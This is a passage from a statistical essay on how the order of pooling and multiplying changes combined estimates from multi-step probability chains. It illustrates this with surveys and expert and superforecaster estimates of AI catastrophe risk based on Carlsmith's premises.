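The adjustment is Bayesian updating about whom to trust. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that either Aida's forecast or Bjorn's is right, and that each is equally likely. If step 1 happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's chance of being right by the probability they gave to step 1, then rescales the two chances to sum to 100%. Bjorn expected step 1 and Aida did not, so the analyst's confidence in Bjorn rises from 50% to 91%.

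If a group's opinion is a weighted average both before and after some evidence, and the group updates by Bayes' rule, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this general result to Howard Raiffa in 1968. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Elkin and Pettigrew find it natural that, once the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel's opinion about today's race should count for more than Fang's, because his track record is now better.

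A question that begins "given steps 1 to 3" is about a world where those steps have happened, even though nobody has observed them. In that world, Aida has made three poor forecasts. Averaging the answers with equal weights ignores this.

The weights can be measures of reliability instead of probabilities of being right. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) also treats averaging as a Bayesian update, in this case on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, it equates the weights with truth-conduciveness, a measure of reliability associated with Condorcet's jury theorem on majority voting.

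A betting market can produce the same change in weights without anyone calculating it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, betting the share of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

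Suppose Aida and Bjorn each have $100 and trade a contract that pays $1 if step 1 happens. The price is 54.5 cents. If step 1 happens, Aida has $18.35 (9.2% of the money) and Bjorn has $181.65 (90.8%). A contract on step 2 then trades at 90.8 cents, matching the table.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if two traders in such a market start with equal wealth, the market gives whatever sequence of events occurs at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it. Bjorn gives 94% to all six steps happening, and the average of the totals is 47%, half of his figure. Pooling first with fixed weights has no such guarantee, and here it gives 2.6%, about a thirty-sixth of Bjorn's figure.

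The weights can also move less sharply. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving one's estimate halfway towards the market price before betting. If Aida and Bjorn both do this, their weights at step 2 are about 30% and 70%, and the product of the six prices is 27%. An analyst who thinks a bad forecast at one step is only weak evidence about someone's other answers could adjust the weights similarly.

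The full adjustment always reproduces the multiply-first total, but it also gives group estimates for the individual steps that multiply to that total. Those estimates need careful labelling, because the 99% at step 6 is almost entirely Bjorn's opinion. The method also needs complete answers. If someone skipped step 2, the analyst can't calculate that person's weight at step 3 without filling in the gap.

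### Medians

The median has no equivalent of the covariance identity. Suppose Eva assigns 20% to the first step of a two-step chain and 90% to the second, while Finn assigns 90% and then 20%. Each person's estimates multiply to 18%. Greta assigns the same probability to both steps.

- If Greta gives 60% to each step, the median answer is 60% at both steps, and pooling first gives 36%. The totals are 18%, 18% and 36%, so multiplying first gives 18%.
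- If Greta gives 30% to each step, the median answer is 30% at both steps, and pooling first gives 9%. The totals are 18%, 18% and 9%, so multiplying first again gives 18%.

The product of the medians can therefore be twice or half the median of the products. The covariance is negative in both cases, so its sign does not show which order gives the higher median.

With a median, the two orders agree if the number of people is odd and their estimates rank the same way at every step, because the person in the middle at each step also has the middle total. Averages can still differ widely between the two orders when such a group divides into consistent optimists and pessimists. Suppose someone who gives 60% to all six steps joins Aida and Bjorn. The median is 4.7% in either order, but the average is 32.9% if the analyst multiplies first and 3.2% if the analyst pools first.

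With an even number of people, the median is the average of the two middle answers. Those two people can then produce a gap the same way Aida and Bjorn do, even if the ranking never changes.

Medians also don't give a proper forecast of the whole chain. When Greta answers 60%, the median probabilities are 40% for failing at step 1, 24% for passing step 1 and failing at step 2, and 18% for passing both. These sum to 82%, so an analyst would have to rescale them to reach 100%, and the probability of passing both steps would then no longer be the median of the individual totals.

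### Synthetic forecasts

Some analysts mix people's answers instead of pooling them directly. For each step, they draw a probability from a randomly chosen respondent, then multiply the draws to get one synthetic forecast. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of overall probabilities.

Because the analyst draws a respondent independently at each step, the synthetic forecasts lose any covariance between steps, whether it came from shared errors or real insight. As the number of draws grows, the average of the synthetic totals therefore approaches the product of the step averages. Averaging synthetic forecasts is thus a slower way to get the result of averaging the estimates at each step and then multiplying.

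Aida and Bjorn's answers can form 64 six-step chains, because each step can use either person's answer. Only two of these chains are forecasts that Aida or Bjorn made. The average product across all 64 is 2.6%, and more than half of that comes from the chain that uses only Bjorn's answers. In 42 of the chains, at least three answers are Aida's and the product is below 0.1%.

The mixed chains also limit how far the result of multiplying first can exceed the result of pooling first. The 64 totals include the two real ones, and none is negative, so their sum is at least as large as the sum of the two real totals. The average of the two real totals (multiplying first) can therefore be at most 32 times the average of all 64 (pooling first). For n people and k steps, the limit is n to the power k − 1, so it rises quickly with the size of the group.

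Mixing leaves the raw geometric mean unchanged, because that mean depends on the answers to each step but not on who gave them. However, mixing narrows the spread around that mean. Aida's and Bjorn's real totals each differ from their geometric mean of 0.097% by a factor of about 970. For the synthetic totals, the typical factor (one standard deviation of the logarithm) is about 17, because high and low answers partly cancel.

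That smaller spread affects the other summaries:

| Summary of the totals | Two real forecasts | All 64 synthetic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 2.6% |
| Median | 47% | 0.097% |
| Odds pooling | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| Raw geometric mean | 0.097% | 0.097% |

Odds pooling of the synthetic totals gives 0.10%, compared with 0.40% from the real totals and 20.6% from pooling the odds of each step before multiplying. Bjorn's 94% is half of the real sample but only one of the 64 synthetic totals, so it raises the pooled odds much less in the synthetic case. An analyst who applies odds pooling to synthetic forecasts is multiplying first, but most of the totals being pooled are not forecasts that a real person made.

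## How far did the order move the result in a survey of 42 people?

Bates applied synthetic forecasts to a real survey in 2022 and reported a 1.6% risk of AI catastrophe. Other combinations of pooling rule and order give 2.3%, 9.7%, 17.3% or 18.7% from the same answers.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund wanted arguments that might change its estimates. It put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change.

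### The questions and the answers

The survey adapted Carlsmith's chain to the fund's question. It dropped his 2070 deadline and, because the fund wanted an estimate that assumed AGI would be invented, his first premise. It added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause. The resulting survey had six conditional questions and one that asked directly for the overall probability.

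The 42 respondents came from three online communities with a strong interest in AI risk: LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as full or marginal experts.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
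| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. It scales up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six pooled steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Pooled answers to the direct question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

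According to a footnote, the averages are geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities. Bates preferred them because 99% and 99.99% have almost the same effect on an ordinary average. The 18.7% therefore comes from pooling the odds before multiplying.

Odds pooling doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%, assuming that respondents had meant "almost certain". As a result, a respondent who typed 99.9% counts as more certain than one who typed 100%. The choice of 1% matters only moderately. With 42 people in the pool, replacing a single zero with 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the pooled odds for that step by about 5%.

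Bates also listed flaws in the wording. Respondents understood "alignment" differently. Some, but not all, assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first, which probably made the answers slightly too high.

The experts were more worried overall. Step 5 explains much of the difference, though somewhat less than the "almost all" Bates attributed to it. Putting the experts' 75.9% for step 5 into the chain for all respondents raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, still well short of the experts' 29.6%. Most of the remaining gap comes from step 3.

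### A method from the Fermi paradox

Bates took the idea of synthetic forecasts from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that plausible estimates imply many alien civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. The estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of habitable planets per star and the chance that life arises on one.

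Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, and multiplied the draws. They repeated this many times to get a distribution for the number of civilisations. Because the published estimates of some factors differ by many orders of magnitude, the average number can be large even when there is a good chance that there are none.

Bates explained the point with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion. But seeing none isn't surprising, because it only means the coin landed tails.

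The method produced 5,000 synthetic forecasts from the survey. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6%, the odds pool of all 5,000 forecasts, as the best single estimate.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, whereas Carlsmith's chain produces a probability. The average number of civilisations is misleading in the Fermi case because it is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. In Carlsmith's case, the average is the overall risk. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone sees the coin is 18%.

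### The same answers in each order

In replies to commenters, Bates gave enough further figures to compare both orders under two pooling rules.

| Pooling rule | Pool first | Multiply first, real respondents | Multiply first, synthetic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds pooling | 18.7% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic pooling | 9.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |

Odds pooling gives a higher estimate when the analyst pools first, as it must algebraically, and here the difference is a factor of about eight. Arithmetic pooling is higher by a factor of 1.8 when the analyst multiplies first, which means that answers to different steps tended to be high or low together. The synthetic average of 9.6% is almost the same as the 9.7% obtained by averaging each step and then multiplying, as expected with 5,000 draws.

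The two highest figures, 18.7% and 17.3%, are close even though they come from opposite orders and different rules, so comparing only those two could suggest that the method hardly matters. Of the six figures, only 2.3% and 1.6% lie outside the fund's range of 7% to 35%.

The gap under odds pooling also indicates how much the respondents disagreed. If everyone answered every question, a factor of eight requires G(p) + G(1−p), the sum of the two geometric means at a step, to be about 0.70 or less at a typical step. Two people who answered 15% and 85% would have about that sum. The respondents were therefore less divided than Aida and Bjorn, whose sum was 0.41, but much more divided than two people at 40% and 60%, whose sum was 0.98.

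Yet the gap under arithmetic pooling is modest. Two equal camps, one 22% above the average at every step and the other 22% below it, would produce the same factor of 1.8. The order changes the result of arithmetic pooling only if people's answers to different steps are related, but it can greatly change the result of odds pooling even when they are unrelated, as it did for Cora and Dan.

### Did parameter uncertainty lower the estimate?

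Bates described 18.7% as the estimate with no uncertainty and 1.6% as the estimate with parameter uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the right number for each step. The argument for this starts from a six-step chain in which a typical answer to every step is 60%, for a total of about 5%. If four draws are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the running total is already about 1%. A final draw of 100% leaves that total unchanged, so a high draw can't make up for a low one.

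But a draw of 100% does raise the final total above what was expected, because a typical draw of 60% would have cut the running total by 40%. For example, if five steps are fixed at 60% and the sixth is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, the sixth still averages 60%, and the total is either 1.56% or 7.78%. Those two totals average 4.67%, the same as six steps of 60%.

The geometric mean of the two totals is lower, at 3.48%. As Bates argued, uncertainty about a step produces many low totals and a few high ones. This uncertainty lowers the estimate only if the analyst summarises the totals with something other than their average.

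The survey figures show the same thing. Under arithmetic pooling, the estimate is 9.7% without the random draws and 9.6% with them, so introducing parameter uncertainty makes almost no difference. Under odds pooling, the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% combines two changes:

- Moving the pooling from before the multiplication to after it lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 2.3%, by a factor of 8.1. This uses only the respondents' real chains, with no synthetic forecasts.
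- Mixing the respondents' answers lowers it from 2.3% to 1.6%, by a further factor of 1.4.

On a logarithmic scale, the change of order accounts for about 85% of the fall. Bates didn't present this breakdown. It is an inference from the published totals, and it depends on how comparable they are.

The order has such a large effect for the same reason as in Cora and Dan's case. Pooling first keeps the full influence of answers near 100%, while multiplying first removes most of it.

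The smaller factor, 1.4, is less reliable. Some respondents skipped questions, and Bates didn't explain how the personal totals handled the gaps. The synthetic method draws only from the answers that exist. For the personal totals, multiplying only the steps a person answered would make that person's total too high, and leaving the person out would change who was in the pool. The 1.6% is also approximate, because the computer could not take the 5,000th root that the geometric mean required. A commenter pointed out that averaging the logarithms would have avoided the problem.

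These issues may explain some of the difference. With complete answers, mixing leaves the raw geometric mean of the totals unchanged, so it can lower the odds pool only by raising the geometric mean of the probabilities of safety. For mixing to account for the whole drop from 2.3% to 1.6%, that geometric mean would have to be about two thirds or less among the real respondents, although their average probability of safety was 82.7%. This is possible if a few respondents were nearly certain of catastrophe. Otherwise, some of the drop must come from missing answers or the approximation.

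One commenter told Bates that either most respondents had given probabilities that were too high or the risk was well above 1.6%. Bates chose the first option, arguing that respondents had given single numbers for probabilities they were uncertain about.

A single probability can already include a respondent's uncertainty about the right figure. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the right figure is 70%, and a 60% chance that it is 45%, should answer 55%. Adding more uncertainty afterwards counts it twice unless respondents left it out of their answers, and the survey gives no evidence that they did.

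### What the sensitivity checks tested

Bates ran several checks on the result, which mostly confirm that the synthetic method behaves as the mathematics predicts.

The first used only the experts' answers. The second used the probabilities from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, with their odds multiplied by 1.5 to match the fund's overall estimate. Bates admitted that this adjustment had no methodological justification. In both cases, about 35% to 40% of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis, and the odds pool was higher.

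Bates also tested whether the method produces low estimates regardless of its inputs. The test used 20 variations of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, all within 1% of the original, and drew synthetic forecasts from them. The result was almost exactly Carlsmith's original estimate, which rules out a basic error in the calculation. But the test can't show whether uncertainty or the order of operations caused the fall from 18.7%, because with so little disagreement every rule gives nearly the same answer in either order.

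In a third kind of check, Bates merged some steps that might be redundant, leaving four, by multiplying each person's answers to those steps. There were fewer extremely low forecasts, but the odds pool barely changed, which Bates took as evidence that the number of steps didn't explain the result. However, the check would have come out much the same for almost any chain. With complete answers, merging steps doesn't change the raw geometric mean of the totals, and for low totals the odds pool stays close to that mean.

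At a commenter's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question and repeated the simulation. The odds pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%. After that, only the answers to step 5 still differed by a factor of ten or more. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked. The headline estimate therefore depended heavily on a few extreme answers, and removing them changed it much more than mixing the respondents had.

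### Were the respondents consistent?

Bates considered the answers internally valid because the direct estimates pooled to 23.2%, close to the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Agreement between the two is some reassurance that people understood the chain of steps.

The 18.7% figure is the product of six group answers, so it doesn't summarize the respondents' own chains. Testing whether people were consistent requires comparing each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's six answers, or at least pooling both sets of totals by the same rule. Odds pooling gives 23.2% for the direct estimates and 2.3% for the products, a tenfold difference.

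The difference is even larger in odds. The ratio of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the individual ratios, so if the same people answered every question, their direct odds were on average about 13 times the odds implied by their own chains. A few people with one very low answer in their chains could account for much of that average. The published figures don't show how many respondents gave direct and chained estimates that roughly agreed.

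Some of the difference could be reasonable, because a catastrophe might happen by a route that the six steps leave out but a direct estimate would include. Such routes would have to account for most of the risk to explain a factor of ten, though. Respondents may also have given step probabilities that were too low or direct estimates that were too high. Whatever the explanation, the agreement between 23.2% and 18.7% does not support the claim of consistency.

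When a commenter asked why 18.7% was so far above 1.6%, Bates agreed that the table's last line switched from pooling answers to multiplying pooled answers, and called this "a tiny bit naughty". Bates made the switch because earlier work had implicitly done the same, and to show the resulting discrepancy.

### The dispute over correlated answers

The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn used them to object that the synthetic method treats each person's answers as unrelated, when they may all come from a single worldview. The commenter also wanted forecasters who make an early mistake to get less weight at later steps, as they do under the Bayesian adjustment.

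Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but doubted that it changed much in practice. The survey answers showed more correlations than chance would produce. Most involved the question about alignment, and more were positive than negative. Bates accepted that as some evidence of general optimism or pessimism. For Aida and Bjorn, Bates still preferred 0.4% to 47%, because averaging loses the information that Aida's estimate is one in a million rather than one in a hundred. The commenter found the correlations reassuringly small, and now objected only to assuming complete independence.

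A different commenter suggested comparing the synthetic totals with the real ones, since the two should have the same distribution if people's answers to different steps are unrelated. Bates made the comparison, which produced the 2.3% and the 17.3%, and estimated that ignoring correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%. Given how uncertain the subject was, Bates didn't think this invalidated the result.

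The fall in the average is better evidence about correlation than the fall in the odds pool. When the respondents are mixed, the average falls by 44%, from 17.3% to 9.6%, as a direct result of correlation between the steps. The odds pool falls by 30%, but it is mostly insensitive to who gave which answer, so a small change in it would not show that the answers were unrelated.

Another of Bates's replies gives a clearer picture of where the links are. It counts the respondents who gave any step less than 10%:

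| Answers below 10% | Respondents | Expected if the low answers fell at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | about 26 |
| One | 5 | about 13 |
| Two | 2 | about 3 |
| Three or more | 3 | about 0.3 |

The last column is calculated from the total of 19 low answers out of a possible 252, assuming that each answer was equally likely to be low. Five people gave 14 of the 19 low answers. Bates saw some evidence of optimism bias in the counts, but not enough to overturn the conclusion.

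Mixing answers from different respondents spreads those low answers across more chains. Ten of the 42 real chains (24%) contain an answer below 10%, but at least 37% of the synthetic chains would contain one if there were no gaps in the data. An optimist who gives three very low answers produces one very low total in the real data, but in the synthetic data each of those answers can lower a different set of forecasts.

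Whether this is a fault depends on why people's answers to the different steps are correlated. The commenter who proposed the test argued that mixing is useful if the correlations come mostly from errors of reasoning, such as a habit of giving low numbers, and harmful if they reflect a real connection between the steps. The survey can't show which is the case because it records people's probabilities but not their reasons.

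### The dispute over betting odds

The fund had asked for probabilities that could serve as fair betting odds. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no role in the contest, argued that this called for an average over the possible worlds, not a geometric mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of heads. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% gives 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails.

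Bates replied that the essay used geometric means of odds, which give 50% in this example, and corrected the text where it had left out the words "of odds". The commenter agreed that this was better but gave a second example where the problem remains. A player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

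These are the same totals as Cora and Dan's. The average is 25%, and odds pooling gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, a 25% chance of winning makes the bet worth $5 on average, so the player should take it. Someone who trusted the 9% would expect to lose about $11 and turn it down.

The objection applies to the essay's own figures. Bates treated the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds and gave a 7.6% probability to worlds where the risk is above 35%. Another commenter multiplied the two numbers and found that those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall risk. The overall estimate therefore cannot consistently be as low as 1.6%. If the synthetic forecasts are possible worlds, the overall probability is their average, 9.6%.

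The geometric mean is easier to defend if the forecasts are opinions. The FTX Foundation commenter thought it reasonable to pool experts' estimates of each step geometrically, then take an ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty before placing a bet. On that view, however, a synthetic forecast below 3% combines several people's opinions, and the share of such forecasts is not the probability that the real risk is below 3%.

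Bates saw no principled reason to prefer either mean, and withdrew a footnote in the essay that had defended the geometric mean in terms of betting. Both means summarise a distribution, and Bates thought the distribution was what mattered for policy. In Bates's example, houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the other houses in the neighbourhood have a 1% chance. The average risk might be 10%, but an owner would do better to find out who wired the house than to prepare for a 10% risk.

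That argument works because the owner knows what separates the dangerous houses from the safe ones and can check for it. The FTX Foundation commenter replied that a spread of probabilities means little without an explanation of what separates the high ones from the low ones. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. All three correctly describe the same risk, and they suggest different policies only if we know which part of the uncertainty people can affect.

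That explanation can't come from the survey, because respondents gave only one number per step. Someone who thinks survival depends on a fair coin toss would answer 50%. So would someone who thinks the problem is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Only the second person thinks we may already live in a low-risk world, but their answers are identical, and so are any synthetic forecasts drawn from them.

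## What happens to the estimates made on Carlsmith's six premises?

Bates published pooled figures for the survey but not the full set of answers, so others can't check the totals used to compare the two orders. Carlsmith's report also drew estimates from invited reviewers and professional forecasters, whose individual answers are public, so anyone can redo the calculation in both orders. All of these estimates date from 2021 to 2023.

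### Carlsmith's own chain

Carlsmith estimated the six premises at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to 5.1%. He treated the total as tentative, and in reply to a reader he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to above 10% but didn't specify which premises had changed. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 78% would bring the product up to 10%, as would many combinations of smaller changes across several premises. An analyst who wants to pool premise by premise therefore has to use Carlsmith's 2021 answers, although Carlsmith no longer holds the total they imply.

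### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and the company Good Judgment recruits them for paid projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and answer his questions. It also commissioned forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how likely AGI is to end humanity or permanently curtail humanity's potential.

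Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, answered the questions in September 2022 without seeing one another's work. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and some other superforecasters added theirs. A final round of updates followed in May 2023. The table gives the median answer in each round.

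| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
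| Published overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters' median estimates for premises 1 to 3 multiplied to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiplied to only 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

Between the rounds, the product of the medians fell by a factor of about four, while the median overall estimate roughly tripled (last two rows). Someone who looked only at the estimates for the separate premises would have concluded that the group had become less worried. Other forecasters had joined by the later round, so these changes do not show that the original 21 changed their minds.

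### Where the 1% comes from

Carlsmith noted that the published overall figure of 1% differs "somewhat" from the product of the medians. He calculated that the medians imply chances of about 10% for trillion-dollar damage, 0.5% for full disempowerment and 0.2% for existential catastrophe. The published figure is five times that 0.2%.

The survey had a separate question for the overall probability, and the 1% is the median of the forecasters' answers to it. Each May 2023 figure is the median of everyone's last forecast on that question. A forecaster's overall answer did not have to match the product of their other answers.

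In September 2022 it usually did match. Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every premise, and for 13 of them the stated total agrees with the product after rounding. Two others answered the overall question with "less than 1%" and "20% or around 0%". The remaining five stated totals that differ from their products, and for two of them the difference is enormous:

- Expert 4 answered 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, which multiply to 0.007%, but gave an overall probability of 5%.
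- Expert 9 answered 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%, but gave an overall probability of 15%.

One possible explanation is that both partly ignored the word "given" in the later premises. Someone who thinks disempowerment has a 5% chance of happening at all, and writes 5% for premise 5, has already allowed for premises 1 to 4, so multiplying counts those premises twice. Expert 4's last four numbers, including the overall one, all lie between 5% and 7%, as they might if each were an unconditional probability.

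These inconsistencies hardly affect the median. Among the 18 forecasters who gave a numerical total, the median is 0.25% for the stated totals and 0.20% for the products. The average changes more, from 2.6% for the stated totals to 1.6% for the products, and Experts 4 and 9 account for much of that difference.

The spreadsheet doesn't include the individual forecasts from May 2023, so no one can use it to split the later gap between 0.2% and 1% in the same way. Some of the gap may exist because forecasters stated totals higher than the product of their own estimates, and some because the product of the medians generally differs from the median of the products.

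### The same 20 forecasters in both orders

The individual answers from September 2022 allow a comparison of the two orders. It uses the 20 complete chains and excludes the stated totals.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pooling | 1.48% | 0.89% |
| Median | 0.14% | 1.0% |

The order of pooling and multiplying affects the median more than the average, and in the opposite direction. With 20 people whose rankings change from premise to premise, multiplying the median answers to each premise gives a higher risk than taking the median of each person's own product. In May 2023 the difference was reversed, at least when measured against the stated totals.

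Non-expert 6 accounts for almost the whole gap under arithmetic pooling. This forecaster answered 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20% and 99%, for a total of 16%, which is more than half of the sum of all 20 totals. Without this forecaster, averaging gives 0.7% in either order, because the high and low answers of the other 19 happen to offset each other.

Odds pooling can't produce a usable figure from these answers, because Expert 2 answered 0.0% to premise 5, and premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 each received at least one answer of 100%. If the analyst pooled the odds for each premise separately, only the timelines figure would reflect the opinions of all 20 people.

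### The separate forecast about AGI

The forecasters seemed more worried when they answered the supplementary questions, which used no chain of premises. Their median estimates were 40% for AGI by 2070 and, assuming AGI exists by then, 6% for extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% on Carlsmith's premises.

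Carlsmith's question covers catastrophes up to 2070, while the supplementary question allows another 130 years. Some of that extra time could matter a great deal if AGI arrives only shortly before 2070. The supplementary question also includes catastrophes in which one of the six premises does not hold.

The two questions also start from different technologies. The group gave 80% to APS systems being possible and affordable by 2070, but only 40% to AGI existing by then. Carlsmith pointed out that the two answers are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, though he left open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Because the questions differ in so many ways, the 6% is weak evidence that the chain of premises made the 1% too low.

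### Nine reviewers in both orders

The other set of estimates comes from 12 people who reviewed Carlsmith's report and allowed him to publish their comments. Nine gave a number for each of the six premises. Most work in AI safety or philosophy, and Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team. Their answers are below, with the pooled answers to each premise in the last two rows.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
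|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
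| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Arithmetic pooling | 61.9% | 67.2% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 83.8% | 5.6% | |
| Odds pooling | 63.8% | 70.4% | 39.1% | 59.6% | 48.8% | 90.4% | 4.6% | |

Pooling each premise first gives 5.6% and 4.6%, which are close to each other and to Carlsmith's own 5.1%. Multiplying first gives nine products, whose average is 11.2% and whose pooled odds correspond to 1.3%. The choice between averaging and odds pooling therefore barely matters when the premises are pooled first, but it changes the answer by a factor of more than eight when they are multiplied first.

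Raw geometric pooling gives 1.2% whether the estimates are pooled or multiplied first. Joint geometric pooling gives 1.8%. The median product is Tarsney's 3.5%, but multiplying the medians for the separate premises gives 9.6%.

Correctly applied formulas can therefore produce pooled estimates from 1.2% to 11.2% from these 54 answers. Under arithmetic pooling, the two orders of multiplying and pooling give results that differ by a factor of two, similar to the factor of 1.8 in Bates's survey. Under odds pooling, they differ by a factor of more than three, well below the factor of eight in that survey.

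### Thorstad and Kokotajlo

Removing one reviewer at a time shows whose answers affect the result most. The philosopher David Thorstad has by far the lowest overall estimate, about two in ten million, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has the highest.

| Reviewers included | Arithmetic, multiply first | Arithmetic, pool first | Odds, multiply first | Odds, pool first | Raw geometric, either order |
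|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 11.2% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Without Thorstad | 12.6% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Without Kokotajlo | 7.1% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

Thorstad is one of nine people, but his answers explain much of the gap under odds pooling. Without them, the pool-first result is about twice the multiply-first result instead of more than three times. Including them also lowers the multiply-first estimate from 5.2% to 1.3%.

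He has less effect when the analyst pools first because his two lowest answers each lower the group's figure for only one premise. They lower the odds pool from 59% to 39% on alignment difficulty and from 65% to 49% on disempowerment. His 98% on premise 6 slightly raises the group's figure there. If the analyst multiplies first, his low answers combine into one very small product before they are pooled with anyone else's, and the 98% makes almost no difference.

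The odds pooling of the totals also depends on the exact size of his lowest answer. If he had put 1% on premise 3 instead of 0.1%, it would give 1.7% instead of 1.3%, while the average of the totals would stay at 11.2%. Probably no one can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance on a question like this one.

Under arithmetic pooling, Kokotajlo's estimates have the largest effect on the gap. Leaving them out shrinks it from 5.6 percentage points to 3.1. His product and that of Eli Lifland, another forecaster, make up 73% of the sum of the nine products. With the changing weights that reproduce 11.2% premise by premise, the two have 71% of the weight by premise 6.

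The order of pooling and multiplying still matters after removing either reviewer. These removals are not a recommendation to discard a reviewer, since Thorstad's scepticism about permanent disempowerment and Kokotajlo's pessimism about society's response to warning signs are both substantive positions. But an analyst who reports one pooled figure should know that it may depend mainly on how the chosen rule treats one of them.

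### People who don't fit the chain

Kokotajlo is also the only one of the nine whose stated total is far from his product. He put the overall risk at 65%, although his answers multiply to 43.5%. In his review, he raises the worry that staged estimates mislead, so he may not accept the product as his opinion. The spreadsheet labels the overall column "not necessarily calculated from previous premises". Using the nine stated totals instead of the products raises the average from 11.2% to 13.6%, almost entirely because of him.

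Three reviewers are missing from the calculation because they did not give six usable numbers. Their reasons differ.

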